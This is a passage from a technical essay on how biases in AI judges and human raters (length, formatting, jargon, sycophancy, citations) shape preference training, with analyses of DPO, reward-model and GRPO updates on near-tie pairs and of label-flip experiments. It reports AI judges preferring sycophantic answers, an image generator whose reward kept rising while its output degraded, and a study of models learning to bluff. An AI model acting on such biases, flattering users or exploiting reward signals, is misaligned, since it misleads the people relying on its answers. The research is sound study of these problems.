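Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry model of these votes, much like the bias term in the worked example at the start. Length had the largest effect, and formatting had a smaller one. After this correction for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

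Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar pattern among users of a chat application. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than the other answer, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also favoured richer formatting and answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associate a wait with careful thought. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) had already reported that length correlated with the labels in preference datasets used for training.

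None of this separates a preference for length from a preference for content, because longer answers often contain more. Li and colleagues note, for example, that working through the steps of a reasoning question makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Hosking's raters preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem.

Some evidence suggests that older AI judges favoured longer answers more strongly than people did. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected the judge's verdicts for length, which raised the correlation between its ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's human voters also favoured longer answers, so if the judge's bias had been equally strong, removing it should have made the two rankings less alike.

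Newer judges fit this pattern less well. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* padded answers to maths and science questions and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, while five judges from 2026 penalised it. When the better answer was padded, all five switched to the worse one often enough for the paper to call it a bias. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which covers questions about code, AI judges gave lower scores than people did to answers of every length. The gap between AI and human scores slightly favoured long answers, but length explained only about 3% of its variation.

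### People and models on the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models directly, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (agreeing with users and validating their opinions). A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. These two rewrites formed the pair, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

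For each feature, three people voted on each of 100 pairs of answers, and the majority decided. Crowd workers voted on four of the features, and the researchers voted on vagueness because those questions needed expertise. Four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then chose between the same answers. The table shows how often each group chose the answer with more of the feature. The human figures exclude pairs without a clear majority.

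| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 33.7% | 60.1% (reward models) |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% (reward models) |
| List structure | about 90% | 89.5% (reward models) |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | 75–85% (AI judges) |

People mostly rejected the longer answers, which seems to contradict the Arena votes. But here the rewriting model had to add length and change nothing else, so the extra words added little content. The two results are consistent if people like longer answers for their content and dislike padding.

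The gap on sycophancy is large. If the two answers in each pair were equally good, choosing the sycophantic one 75% to 85% of the time would mean a bias of 1.1 to 1.7 on the Bradley–Terry scale, compared with roughly zero for people. The four reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did. On lists, the reward models and people agreed almost completely.

That agreement may not extend to other kinds of formatting. On the 30 pairs from Soumik's test where people were close to evenly split, four of the five judges chose markdown over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose markdown 53% of the time, which was close to the human rate.

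Averaged over the five features, the amount of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer was structured, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time, and when only one answer had jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. The reward models may have turned such weak patterns into stronger preferences. The researchers treat those labels as human, so collecting labels from people does not by itself prevent a reward model from becoming more biased than its raters.

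They then tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs, 500 to 1,000 for each feature. To make these, they took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and left the label unchanged. After further training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. The models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

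Agreement clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. For length, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. For lists and sycophancy, disagreement rose slightly because the reward models had not been overusing those features. The correction did not cover the AI judges, which were the ones that strongly favored sycophancy. It may also be poorly suited to near-ties. The new pairs always put the feature on the worse answer, so they could teach a reward model to penalize the feature even when two answers are equally good and neither should be preferred.

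### Citations affect judges differently

Some features affect one AI judge but not another, so it is hard to say whether AI judges as a group share a human bias. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied answers to scientific questions, using 12,249 comparisons from the SciArena dataset and 169 from ResearchQA. Researchers and PhD-level annotators had already voted on these pairs, and four open models judged them again. A regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning. The effects below are for an increase of one standard deviation, with the other features held constant.

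On SciArena, citing a wider range of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with human raters and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with AI judges, about three to four times as much. More citations lowered the chance by 3.5 points with human raters and by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic, a model built for judging, but had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen as the judge.

The results for length depended on the dataset. On SciArena, length had no significant effect on people's votes, while Gemma and Qwen strongly favored longer answers. On ResearchQA, greater length raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 21.4 points with people but by only 5.9 to 11.2 points with three of the judges. It had no significant effect on Skywork-Critic's choices. But every ResearchQA pair came from the same two models. If one of them usually wrote both the longer and the better answer,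 its quality would appear in the regression as a preference for length.

People on ResearchQA also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list, by 10.1 points, and the judges did not show the same strong effect. Only the human annotators could open the cited sources to check the evidence.

Other tests of citations gave opposite results. GPT-5.5 rewarded decorative citations in the experiment by Zhao, Wang and Chen, but in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* judges from 2026 tended to stop preferring a better answer once it included an invented citation. Some of those citations were implausible, so the judges may have been right to reject them. Still, a developer cannot infer one judge's reaction to citations from another's.

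### How consistent are people and judges?

The clearest evidence on consistency comes from a study of short stories. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason at length before answering (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a model without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). An AI judge built from several Llama and Qwen models scored each story separately, and the story with the higher score won.

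The readers gave 55.2% of their votes to the reasoning models, but individual readers ranged from 36.7% to 80%. Two readers preferred the same story only 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. The judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs. In the DeepSeek pairs, it chose DeepSeek-R1 95% of the time, while readers gave that model only 42.9% of their votes. Training a policy on one reader vote per pair would have used about 33 labels for the reasoning models and 27 against, compared with 59 and 1 from the judge.

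The judge's scores differed by only 0.41 points on average on a five-point scale, yet its verdicts were almost unanimous, which is how the threshold judge from the first section behaves. The researchers had chosen the judge's configuration because its scores correlated well with human ratings (0.64) on an older set of stories, where the gaps in quality were larger. That agreement evidently did not carry over to close pairs.

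There is no correct answer to which story is better, and the judge may have detected a small real difference that the readers' varied tastes obscured. Both the judge and the readers tended to favour stories with shorter sentences, which GPT-5 wrote. But sentence length hardly differed between the DeepSeek stories, so it cannot explain the judge's verdicts on those. The sample is also small, and the readers had to pick a story even when they had no preference.

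The crowd workers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* disagreed with one another too. Their agreement rates imply that all three voted the same way on about one in six of the length pairs and just over one in five of the sycophancy pairs. Three coin flips would match one time in four, but the comparison is rough because workers could also vote for a tie. The human rate of 50% on sycophancy therefore seems to reflect disagreement or weak preferences, while the AI judges picked the sycophantic answer in most pairs.

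When a developer pools labels from many human raters, their differing preferences can partly cancel out (see the next section), whereas a single AI judge applies the same bias to every close pair. This gives human labels an advantage even when the average bias is the same, but only for preferences on which people differ. If most raters trust a confident tone, adding more raters won't remove that bias. Disagreement among raters also adds noise to the labels, which can itself make the trained policy worse.

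A developer could try to get the same benefit from a panel of AI judges, since some favour longer answers and others shorter ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show why this helps less than expected. They measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges and concluded that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of judges gives the same result:

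effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. With a correlation of 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. Some shared errors occur because the questions are hard, not because the judges share biases.

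### Why "no worse than people" does not mean "harmless"

If an AI judge and a group of human raters had the same bias, equally strong and equally consistent, replacing one with the other would not change the policy. The sceptic would then have refuted the claim that AI judges are worse than people. But either set of labels could still produce a policy that writes longer or more confident answers than it would have learned to write from unbiased labels. Like the parity result, this equality would help a developer choose between human raters and an AI judge, but not decide whether to correct the judge's bias.

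A formatting bias can be widely shared and still change a model. *From Lists to Emojis* found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly prefer answers with lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also found that less than 1% biased data was enough to inject a significant bias.

The argument that models should give people what they like is fairly convincing for lists, which people chose about as often as the reward models did. It is much less convincing for a confident tone, because a reader who follows a wrong step in a how-to guide is worse off even if they liked how it sounded.

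## Do near-tie pairs carry little weight in training?

According to the third sceptical argument, bias decides many close pairs, but the arbitrary labels on those pairs hardly change the model because it learns mostly from pairs with a clear winner. This is roughly right when training uses soft labels or some kinds of reinforcement learning, but wrong when it uses hard labels or the standard form of GRPO.

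### Hard labels

For each pair, a reward model has a margin *m*, which is its score for the labelled winner minus its score for the loser. Training reduces the loss

loss = −log σ(*m*)

The loss is close to zero when the model already scores the winner far above the loser, and large when it ranks the pair the wrong way round. The slope of the loss gives the pair's weight, which is how strongly the pair pushes the margin upwards:

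weight = 1 − σ(*m*) = σ(−*m*)

| Margin | Weight |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.047 |

With hard labels, near-tie pairs get more weight than pairs the model ranks correctly by a wide margin, contrary to the sceptic's claim. A pair with a margin of 0 has more than ten times the weight of a pair with a margin of 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "a form of implicit hard-example mining", because training concentrates on pairs that the model has not yet separated. Only pairs that the model ranks wrongly get more weight than those with a margin of 0.

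DPO uses the same loss, but the policy's own probabilities take the place of the reward model's scores:

*m* = β × [log(π(winner) / π₀(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π₀(loser))]

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a scaling constant. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and every margin is 0. A pair that the judge almost called a tie therefore starts with the same weight, 0.5, as a pair in which one answer is nonsense. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) lists this among DPO's weaknesses and proposes shrinking the update when a preference is uncertain.

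The weights then diverge. Winners in clear pairs share qualities such as being correct and answering the question, so learning from one pair raises the margin on others and their weights fall together. Near-ties have no such difference in quality to learn, but their labels may share the judge's bias.

Suppose the judge behaves like the weighted coin from the first section and picks the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. Because the exceptions are unpredictable, the loss on near-ties is lowest when the model scores the longer answer about 0.5 higher, which corresponds to a 62% win rate. Each near-tie then has a weight of 0.38 if the judge picked the longer answer and 0.62 if it picked the shorter one, for an average of 0.47. If near-ties make up 20% of the dataset, they supply 20% of the total weight at the start of DPO and about 71% once every clear pair has a margin of 3.

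At that point the model has fully learned the judge's bias, so the near-ties' updates toward longer and shorter answers cancel out and no longer change its preference for length. A threshold judge is worse because it picks the longer answer every time, so no near-ties favor the shorter one. The weight of those pairs would fall to 0.047 only if the model scored longer answers 3 points higher, which is six times the judge's actual bias of 0.5.

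In real training, a large model can memorise individual labels, especially if it sees the data several times, and its margins then grow on near-ties too. In a short run, the clear pairs may never reach a margin of 3, which would keep the near-ties' share closer to 20%. The sceptic's argument requires near-ties to be unimportant from the start, and neither possibility makes them so.

Some variants of DPO give extra weight to pairs on which the policy is undecided. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lowers the weight of pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, so that pairs with margins close to zero get the most weight. With a Llama 3 policy, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 54.7%, compared with 48.2% for ordinary DPO. Extra weight on undecided pairs is evidently compatible with a better benchmark score. However, a margin near zero means that the policy does not clearly favour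 either answer, and the answers may still differ a lot in quality.

### How different the two answers are

The weight is only one part of the update. The full gradient for a reward model is

∇loss = −σ(−*m*) × ∇(*r*winner − *r*loser)

where *r* is the model's score. The second factor describes how the model's parameters would have to change to raise one score relative to the other. If the model represents two answers almost identically, any change that raises one score also raises the other, and the two effects nearly cancel.

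Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out the consequences. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, *h*, and a final layer converts that list into a score. For the final layer, the size of the update is exactly

σ(−*m*) × ‖*h*winner − *h*loser‖

The second term is the distance between the two answers in the model's representation. Under a smoothness assumption, this distance also limits the update to the rest of the model. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs whose margins were close to each other and found that the updates still grew with distance. On the RewardBench test, the reasoning pairs were the closest together, since a correct solution and a wrong one may differ in a single step, and they produced the smallest updates.

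This supports the sceptic's argument when the answers are near-duplicates. If two answers differ by one synonym, the judge's choice hardly matters. The Llama model in the first section that trained on its own verdicts wrote increasingly similar answers, so its later pairs probably changed it less too.

But equally good answers can look very different. The two clear explanations from the first section, one in bullet points and the other in paragraphs, may be far apart in the model's representation, so a label based only on the judge's taste in formatting can change the model a lot. The two medical answers that differ only in the dose may be close together, so a label based on a dangerous error may change the model only a little. The direction of the update matters too. When the content is the same, the answers differ mostly in style, so nearly the whole update trains the model to prefer the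 chosen answer's style. In a clear pair, much of the update reflects differences in accuracy and completeness.

Xie and colleagues divided each pair's loss by the distance between its answers, measured relative to a running average. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for one small reward model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for another, while average accuracy rose by 1.3 and 1.7 points. Ordinary training therefore seems to give fine distinctions too little weight compared with broad ones. The correction should also give less weight to near-ties that differ mainly in style, although the experiments did not measure style bias. It would give more weight to arbitrary labels on near-duplicates.

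Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar description of DPO in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, using a simplified linear model. Each pair moves the policy along the difference between the two answers' features, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. They tested how much the choice of losing answer matters by training policies to write code. The winning answers stayed the same and always passed their tests, while the losing answers always failed at least one. A 14-billion-parameter policy's success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when the losing answers came from a 1-billion-parameter model instead of one the policy's own size. The verdicts were the same in both cases, so they alone did not determine what the policy learned. The smaller model's code may also have been worse in ways that the tests did not detect.

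### Soft labels

With a soft label, the sceptic's claim is much closer to the truth. Let *y* be the labelled probability that the longer answer is better and *d* the model's score for it minus its score for the shorter one. The push towards the longer answer is

push = *y* − σ(*d*)

which is the labelled probability minus the predicted one. A hard label is the special case in which *y* is 1 or 0. For two equally good answers that the model has not yet separated, the prediction is 50%.

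| Label on an exact tie | Push towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Soft label, no bias (50%) | 0 |
| Soft label, mild bias (62%) | 0.12 |
| Hard label, weighted coin (62%) | +0.5 or −0.5, averaging 0.12 |
| Hard label, threshold judge | +0.5 every time |

An unbiased tie adds nothing, and a mildly biased one adds about a quarter of what a threshold judge's hard label would.

The hard labels from a weighted coin push the model by 0.12 on average, the same as the soft label, so a soft label removes the coin's randomness but not its bias. The push stops when the model predicts 62%, at which point it has learned the bias at its actual size.

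All this requires a judge whose stated probabilities reflect how close the pair is. If the judge gives one of two tied answers 95%, the push is 0.45, almost as large as with a hard label. Asking for many verdicts and using each answer's share of them as a soft label may not help either, because judges mostly give the same verdict each time, even on close pairs. On the typical question in Yagubyan's test, the resulting label would be about 95%.

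Label smoothing looks similar, but it replaces every hard label with the same less certain value, such as 90%, whether the pair is close or clear. The push from an exact tie falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and so does the initial push from a pair with an obvious winner. When Xie and colleagues tried label smoothing, average accuracy on RewardBench fell slightly for both of their reward models.

Another option is to keep hard labels but multiply the loss by a factor that depends on the quality gap. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a version where the factor is 1 when both answers have the same quality grade, 3 when their grades are adjacent and 10 when they are further apart. A near-tie therefore starts with a tenth of the weight of the clearest pairs. This difference disappears during training. Once a clear pair reaches a margin of 3, its weight is 10 × 0.047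 = 0.47, while a near-tie with a margin of 0 still has a weight of 0.5.

The scheme that this version imitates based its factors on GPT-4o's ratings of the gaps, and a judge that mistakes formatting for quality could rate a tie as a clear win. Xie and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this kind of weighting, which raised average accuracy by 0.3 points for one reward model and lowered it by 0.4 for the other. They suggest that noisy ratings of the gap may be a reason.

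### Small reward gaps in reinforcement learning

When the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the simplest form of reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Rewards of 1, 3, 5 and 7 give advantages of −3, −1, 1 and 3. Rewards of 7.00, 7.02, 7.04 and 7.06 give advantages a hundred times smaller.

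In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this. For a given prompt, the update that comes from rewards is at most proportional to the standard deviation of those rewards. They also sorted prompts into six groups by how much the rewards varied, and found that the reward updates were larger in each group with more variation. The updates from the KL penalty and from a term that encourages varied output stayed about the same across groups. These two terms therefore dominate on prompts where all answers earn nearly equal rewards.

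So the sceptic is right that near ties carry little weight in this version of reinforcement learning, provided that the judge gives equally good answers nearly equal rewards. A strongly biased judge does not. If it adds two points for markdown, the rewards for two equally good answers can differ by two points, and that whole difference trains the policy to use markdown.

### What GRPO does to near-ties

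Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This puts all prompts on the same scale but removes the difference between a large reward gap and a tiny one.

| Rewards | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 7.00, 7.02, 7.04, 7.06 | −0.03, −0.01, 0.01, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
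| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no update |

Only exact ties are harmless. They are common when a program marks answers as right or wrong. *PAPO* (2026) reports one such run, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which the share of samples with no advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training. A judge that gives coarse grades, as GPT-5 did in the first section, would also produce many exact ties. But a single stray grade breaks the tie. If seven answers get 7 and one gets 8, the eighth answer's advantage is 2.65, the same as it would be with a five-point gap.

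When a group has only two answers, GRPO in effect turns the judge's scores into a hard label, because one answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1 unless their rewards are equal. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference in this case.

The division also gives a fixed bias more influence as the policy improves. Suppose half the answers to a prompt are long, and the judge adds 0.5 to the reward of a long answer whatever its quality. If the standard deviation of quality is 1, the average advantage of long answers is 0.49 higher than that of short ones. If the answers become more alike in quality and the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the difference rises to 1.86. Without the division, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

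Developers can leave the division out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares the standard method with two variants. Dr. GRPO drops the division, so small gaps in reward carry little weight again. DAPO discards only groups whose rewards are all equal, so it keeps a group with rewards from 7.00 to 7.06. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) also trained without the division in *Honesty Is a Race*, their study of when models learn to bluff, and report that including it changes how large the reward for honesty must be.

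### Evidence that the division matters

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts, sampling eight answers to each and scoring them with a reward model. They then repeated the training without the division.

| | With division | Without division |
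|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Win rate on creative writing, Arena-Hard | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers to the same prompt, NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |

GPT-4o judged the first two tests, but both correct for length, so longer answers alone probably don't explain the gains. The creative-writing test also corrects for markdown. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other rewards that also favoured variety. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.3 and 3.5 points. The creative-writing result rose by 6.6 points with one reward and fell by 0.9 with the other. The division had little effect with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics problems.

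Their explanation concerns noise. They treat each reward as true quality plus a random error. When the answers differ little in quality, most of the variation in rewards is error, and the division enlarges it to full size. Wang, Gui and colleagues derive a matching lower limit on the random error in GRPO's update:

expected squared error ≥ (1/*K*) × (noise variance / total reward variance) × *S*

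*K* is the number of answers and *S* measures how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to its parameters. The total reward variance includes the noise, so the middle fraction is the share of that variance due to noise. If the answers are truly tied and the judge has no bias, that share is 100%. The update for that prompt is then pure noise, but GRPO gives it the same scale as an update from a prompt with real differences between answers.

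Neither result measures bias. The division enlarges any difference between rewards, including one caused by bias, but a consistent preference for length has a different long-run effect from random error.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on rewards from models that often gave similar images almost the same score. With one reward model, the images became unnaturally dark while the reward kept rising, and with another they became oversaturated. The researchers attribute this to dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which enlarges small biases. When they replaced the scores with each image's win rate in pairwise comparisons within its group, the overall result on their benchmark rose from 63.6% to 69.5%. That comparison changed both the judge and the form of the reward, so it cannot isolate the effect of the division. Win rates can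 also be biased, because a judge that favours some feature when answers are equally good will give high win rates to the answers that have it.

In forecasting, the division can create a systematic bias even when the reward has none. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the policy gives two forecasts, 80% and 95%. The reward is the negative squared error, which on average favours the 80% forecast.

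| | Event happens (80%) | Event does not happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 95% minus reward for 80% | +0.04 | −0.26 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of the 95% forecast in GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The overconfident forecast usually scores slightly better but occasionally scores much worse. After the division, each small gain counts as much as each large loss, so training encourages overconfidence.

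*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives this effect mathematically and finds that the updates are roughly unbiased without the division. *AlphaBet* (2026) tests it by training GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, under two scoring rules. With the division, the model's stated probabilities got progressively worse, mainly because they became too extreme, while its top choice remained about as accurate. The rewards came from real outcomes, so judge bias played no part. The harm came from treating small reward gaps like large ones, and GRPO does the same to near-ties.

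The division does not always make a visible difference. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* found no distinguishable effect with two answers per group and a slightly worse result with four. A developer therefore can't assume that removing the division will improve a given model. But the claim that near-ties carry little weight is false wherever the division is kept and the rewards are not exactly equal.

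### Why bias adds up

Near-ties that each have a small effect can still matter if there are many of them and their effects are in the same direction. In 1,000 near-ties, a judge that picks the longer answer 62% of the time gives longer answers 240 more wins than losses. If the judge picked at random, the expected difference would be zero, with a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32.

| Near-ties | Extra wins for longer answers at 62% | Typical chance deviation with a fair coin |
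|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 2,400 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 24,000 | 316 |

The bias grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so more data makes the noise smaller relative to the bias. With a threshold judge, the longer answer would win all 1,000 pairs, a lead about 32 times as large as chance would typically produce.

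Random noise and a constant push also affect the model's parameters differently. Wang, Gui and colleagues show that if every update is independent random noise with an average of zero, the expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. The typical distance therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps. A constant push in one direction would move the parameters by a distance proportional to the number of steps.

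The push fades as the reward model's predictions come to match the labels, and in reinforcement learning the KL penalty limits how far the policy follows the reward. A steady bias in the labels therefore need not cause unlimited drift.

### Where a model learns the size of the bias

Near-ties also have a special role in determining how large a bias the reward model learns. Training a reward model is logistic regression on differences in reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. In logistic regression, statisticians measure how much one observation reveals about an unknown coefficient by its Fisher information. If the coefficient is the bonus for being longer, and one answer in each pair is longer, the information from one pair is

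information = *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the longer answer wins.

| Quality gap | *p*, before any bias | Information about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |

An exact tie provides more than twice as much information as a pair with a gap of 2, and about 14 times as much as a pair with a gap of 4. When the better answer wins almost every time, its wins are weak evidence of whether length also helped. The formula *p*(1 − *p*) is also the slope of σ, so the win rate shifted most for ties in the first section's worked example.

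The uncertainty in an estimated bias is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. If the quality gaps are known, the uncertainty is about 0.06 with 1,000 exact ties and about 0.24 with 1,000 pairs with a gap of 4. In a dataset of 200 ties and 800 pairs with a gap of 3, the ties provide 58% of the information about the bias.

Clear pairs therefore provide limited protection. If a judge were biased on close pairs and perfectly fair on clear ones, the clear pairs would pull the learned bonus for length towards zero, but each would have much less influence than a near-tie. However, a precisely estimated bias can still be small. Fisher information shows which pairs determine the estimate, but the damage depends on the size of the bias and how strongly the policy is optimized for the reward.

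The sceptic's claim therefore holds or fails according to how the developer turns verdicts into updates:

| Training method | Near-ties count for little when | Near-ties count for a lot when |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model or DPO, hard labels | the two answers are near-duplicates | the answers differ in style, especially late in training |
| Reward model or DPO, soft labels | the judge reports a probability near 50% | the judge is confident about a tie |
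| Loss multiplied by the quality gap | training has just begun and the gap ratings are sound | the clear pairs already have large margins |
| Reinforcement learning without division | the rewards are close together | the bias itself spreads the rewards apart |
| Standard GRPO | the rewards are exactly equal | the rewards differ at all |
| GRPO with a forced ranking | never | always, because equally good answers must get different rewards |

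## What happens when near-tie labels are flipped, dropped, relabelled or marked as ties?

If near-ties hardly mattered, changing or removing their labels would have little effect on the trained model. Several groups have altered labels or removed pairs and then retrained, which offers a practical test of this. But few of them were studying judge bias, and the pairs they call "difficult" are often not near-ties.

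### Random flips

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how much wrong labels harm the models trained on them. The study used DPO to train small T5 models (770 million parameters), which could already summarise Reddit posts or continue a helpful dialogue, on pairs of their own answers. It treated the scores of a much larger reward model, fitted to human preferences, as the truth, both to decide which labels were correct and to evaluate the trained models.

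The experiments used three kinds of label noise. Random noise flips each label with the same probability. Stochastic noise works like the weighted coin from the first section, so it mostly flips close pairs. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score and labels the answer with the higher total as better, which also flips close pairs most often.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the share of wrong labels by ten points lowered the policy's win rate over its starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting model with 45% of labels wrong and fell behind it only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. A stronger KL penalty did not reduce the damage.

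At any given error rate, the three kinds of noise did about the same harm. If errors on close pairs mattered less, as the third sceptical argument holds, stochastic and Gaussian noise should have done less harm than random noise, because more of their errors fall on those pairs. This evidence against the argument is only suggestive, since reaching a high error rate means flipping many pairs that aren't close too, and the experiment could have missed a small difference.

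Newer models show a similar decline. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped labels at random, adding to any errors already in the data, and trained two small policies with DPO. GPT-5 compared the trained policies with the starting models.

| Policy and task | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
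| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Reward models appear even more robust. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four preference datasets and found little loss of accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, 13 of their 16 reward models kept at least 90% of their best accuracy. This measure makes the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A reward model whose best accuracy is 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing at random.

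Shen and colleagues also found out why accuracy holds up. As the share of flipped labels rises, the reward model's predictions move towards 50% instead of reversing. If *p* is the chance that the better answer wins a clean label and η is the flip rate, the model learns

learned probability = (1 − η) × *p* + η × (1 − *p*)

| Quality gap | Better answer wins, clean labels | After 30% random flips |
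|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 65.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 59.2% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The better answer stays ahead in every row as long as η is below one half. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so with enough data it hardly changes, even though a score gap of 4 has shrunk to 0.8. Wang, Liu and colleagues found damage with a harder test, in which reward models picked the best of 20 answers. With 40% of labels flipped at random, a Qwen-based reward model's picks beat an ordinary answer from the same policy 43.9% of the time on dialogue, down from 63.4%.

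### Why random flips do not test bias

A biased judge makes its errors in one direction, which can reverse a preference instead of just weakening it. Suppose half the labels in a dataset favour the shorter answer. We could flip 30% of all labels at random, or flip the same number by reversing 60% of the labels that favour the shorter answer and no others. In pairs where the shorter answer is better by 1, it wins 73% of the clean labels. It still wins 59% after the random flips, but only 29% after the length-based flips, so a reward model fitted to those labels learns to prefer the longer, worse answer. More data with the same bias would make that result more certain, because the errors don't average out.

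For the same reason, corrections designed for noise may fail on bias. Wang, Liu and colleagues rewrote the DPO loss so that training on flipped labels should recover the clean preferences. With 40% of labels flipped, their version raised the Llama policy's win rate on dialogue from 69.8% to 85.6%. The method allows the chance of a wrong label to vary between pairs, but it must stay below one half on every pair. A threshold judge breaks that condition. If it adds 0.5 to the longer answer's score and the shorter answer is better by 0.3, the label is always wrong. The theory also assumes that each pair has a definite winner, so it doesn't cover exact ties.

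### Flips that follow length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error directly by training Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. In one series of runs they flipped some labels at random, and in the other they chose which labels to flip by length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. They used ordinary DPO, a variant for noisy labels called Dr. DPO, and their own method, GAPO. The table shows how often the trained policy's margin agreed with the label on test pairs.

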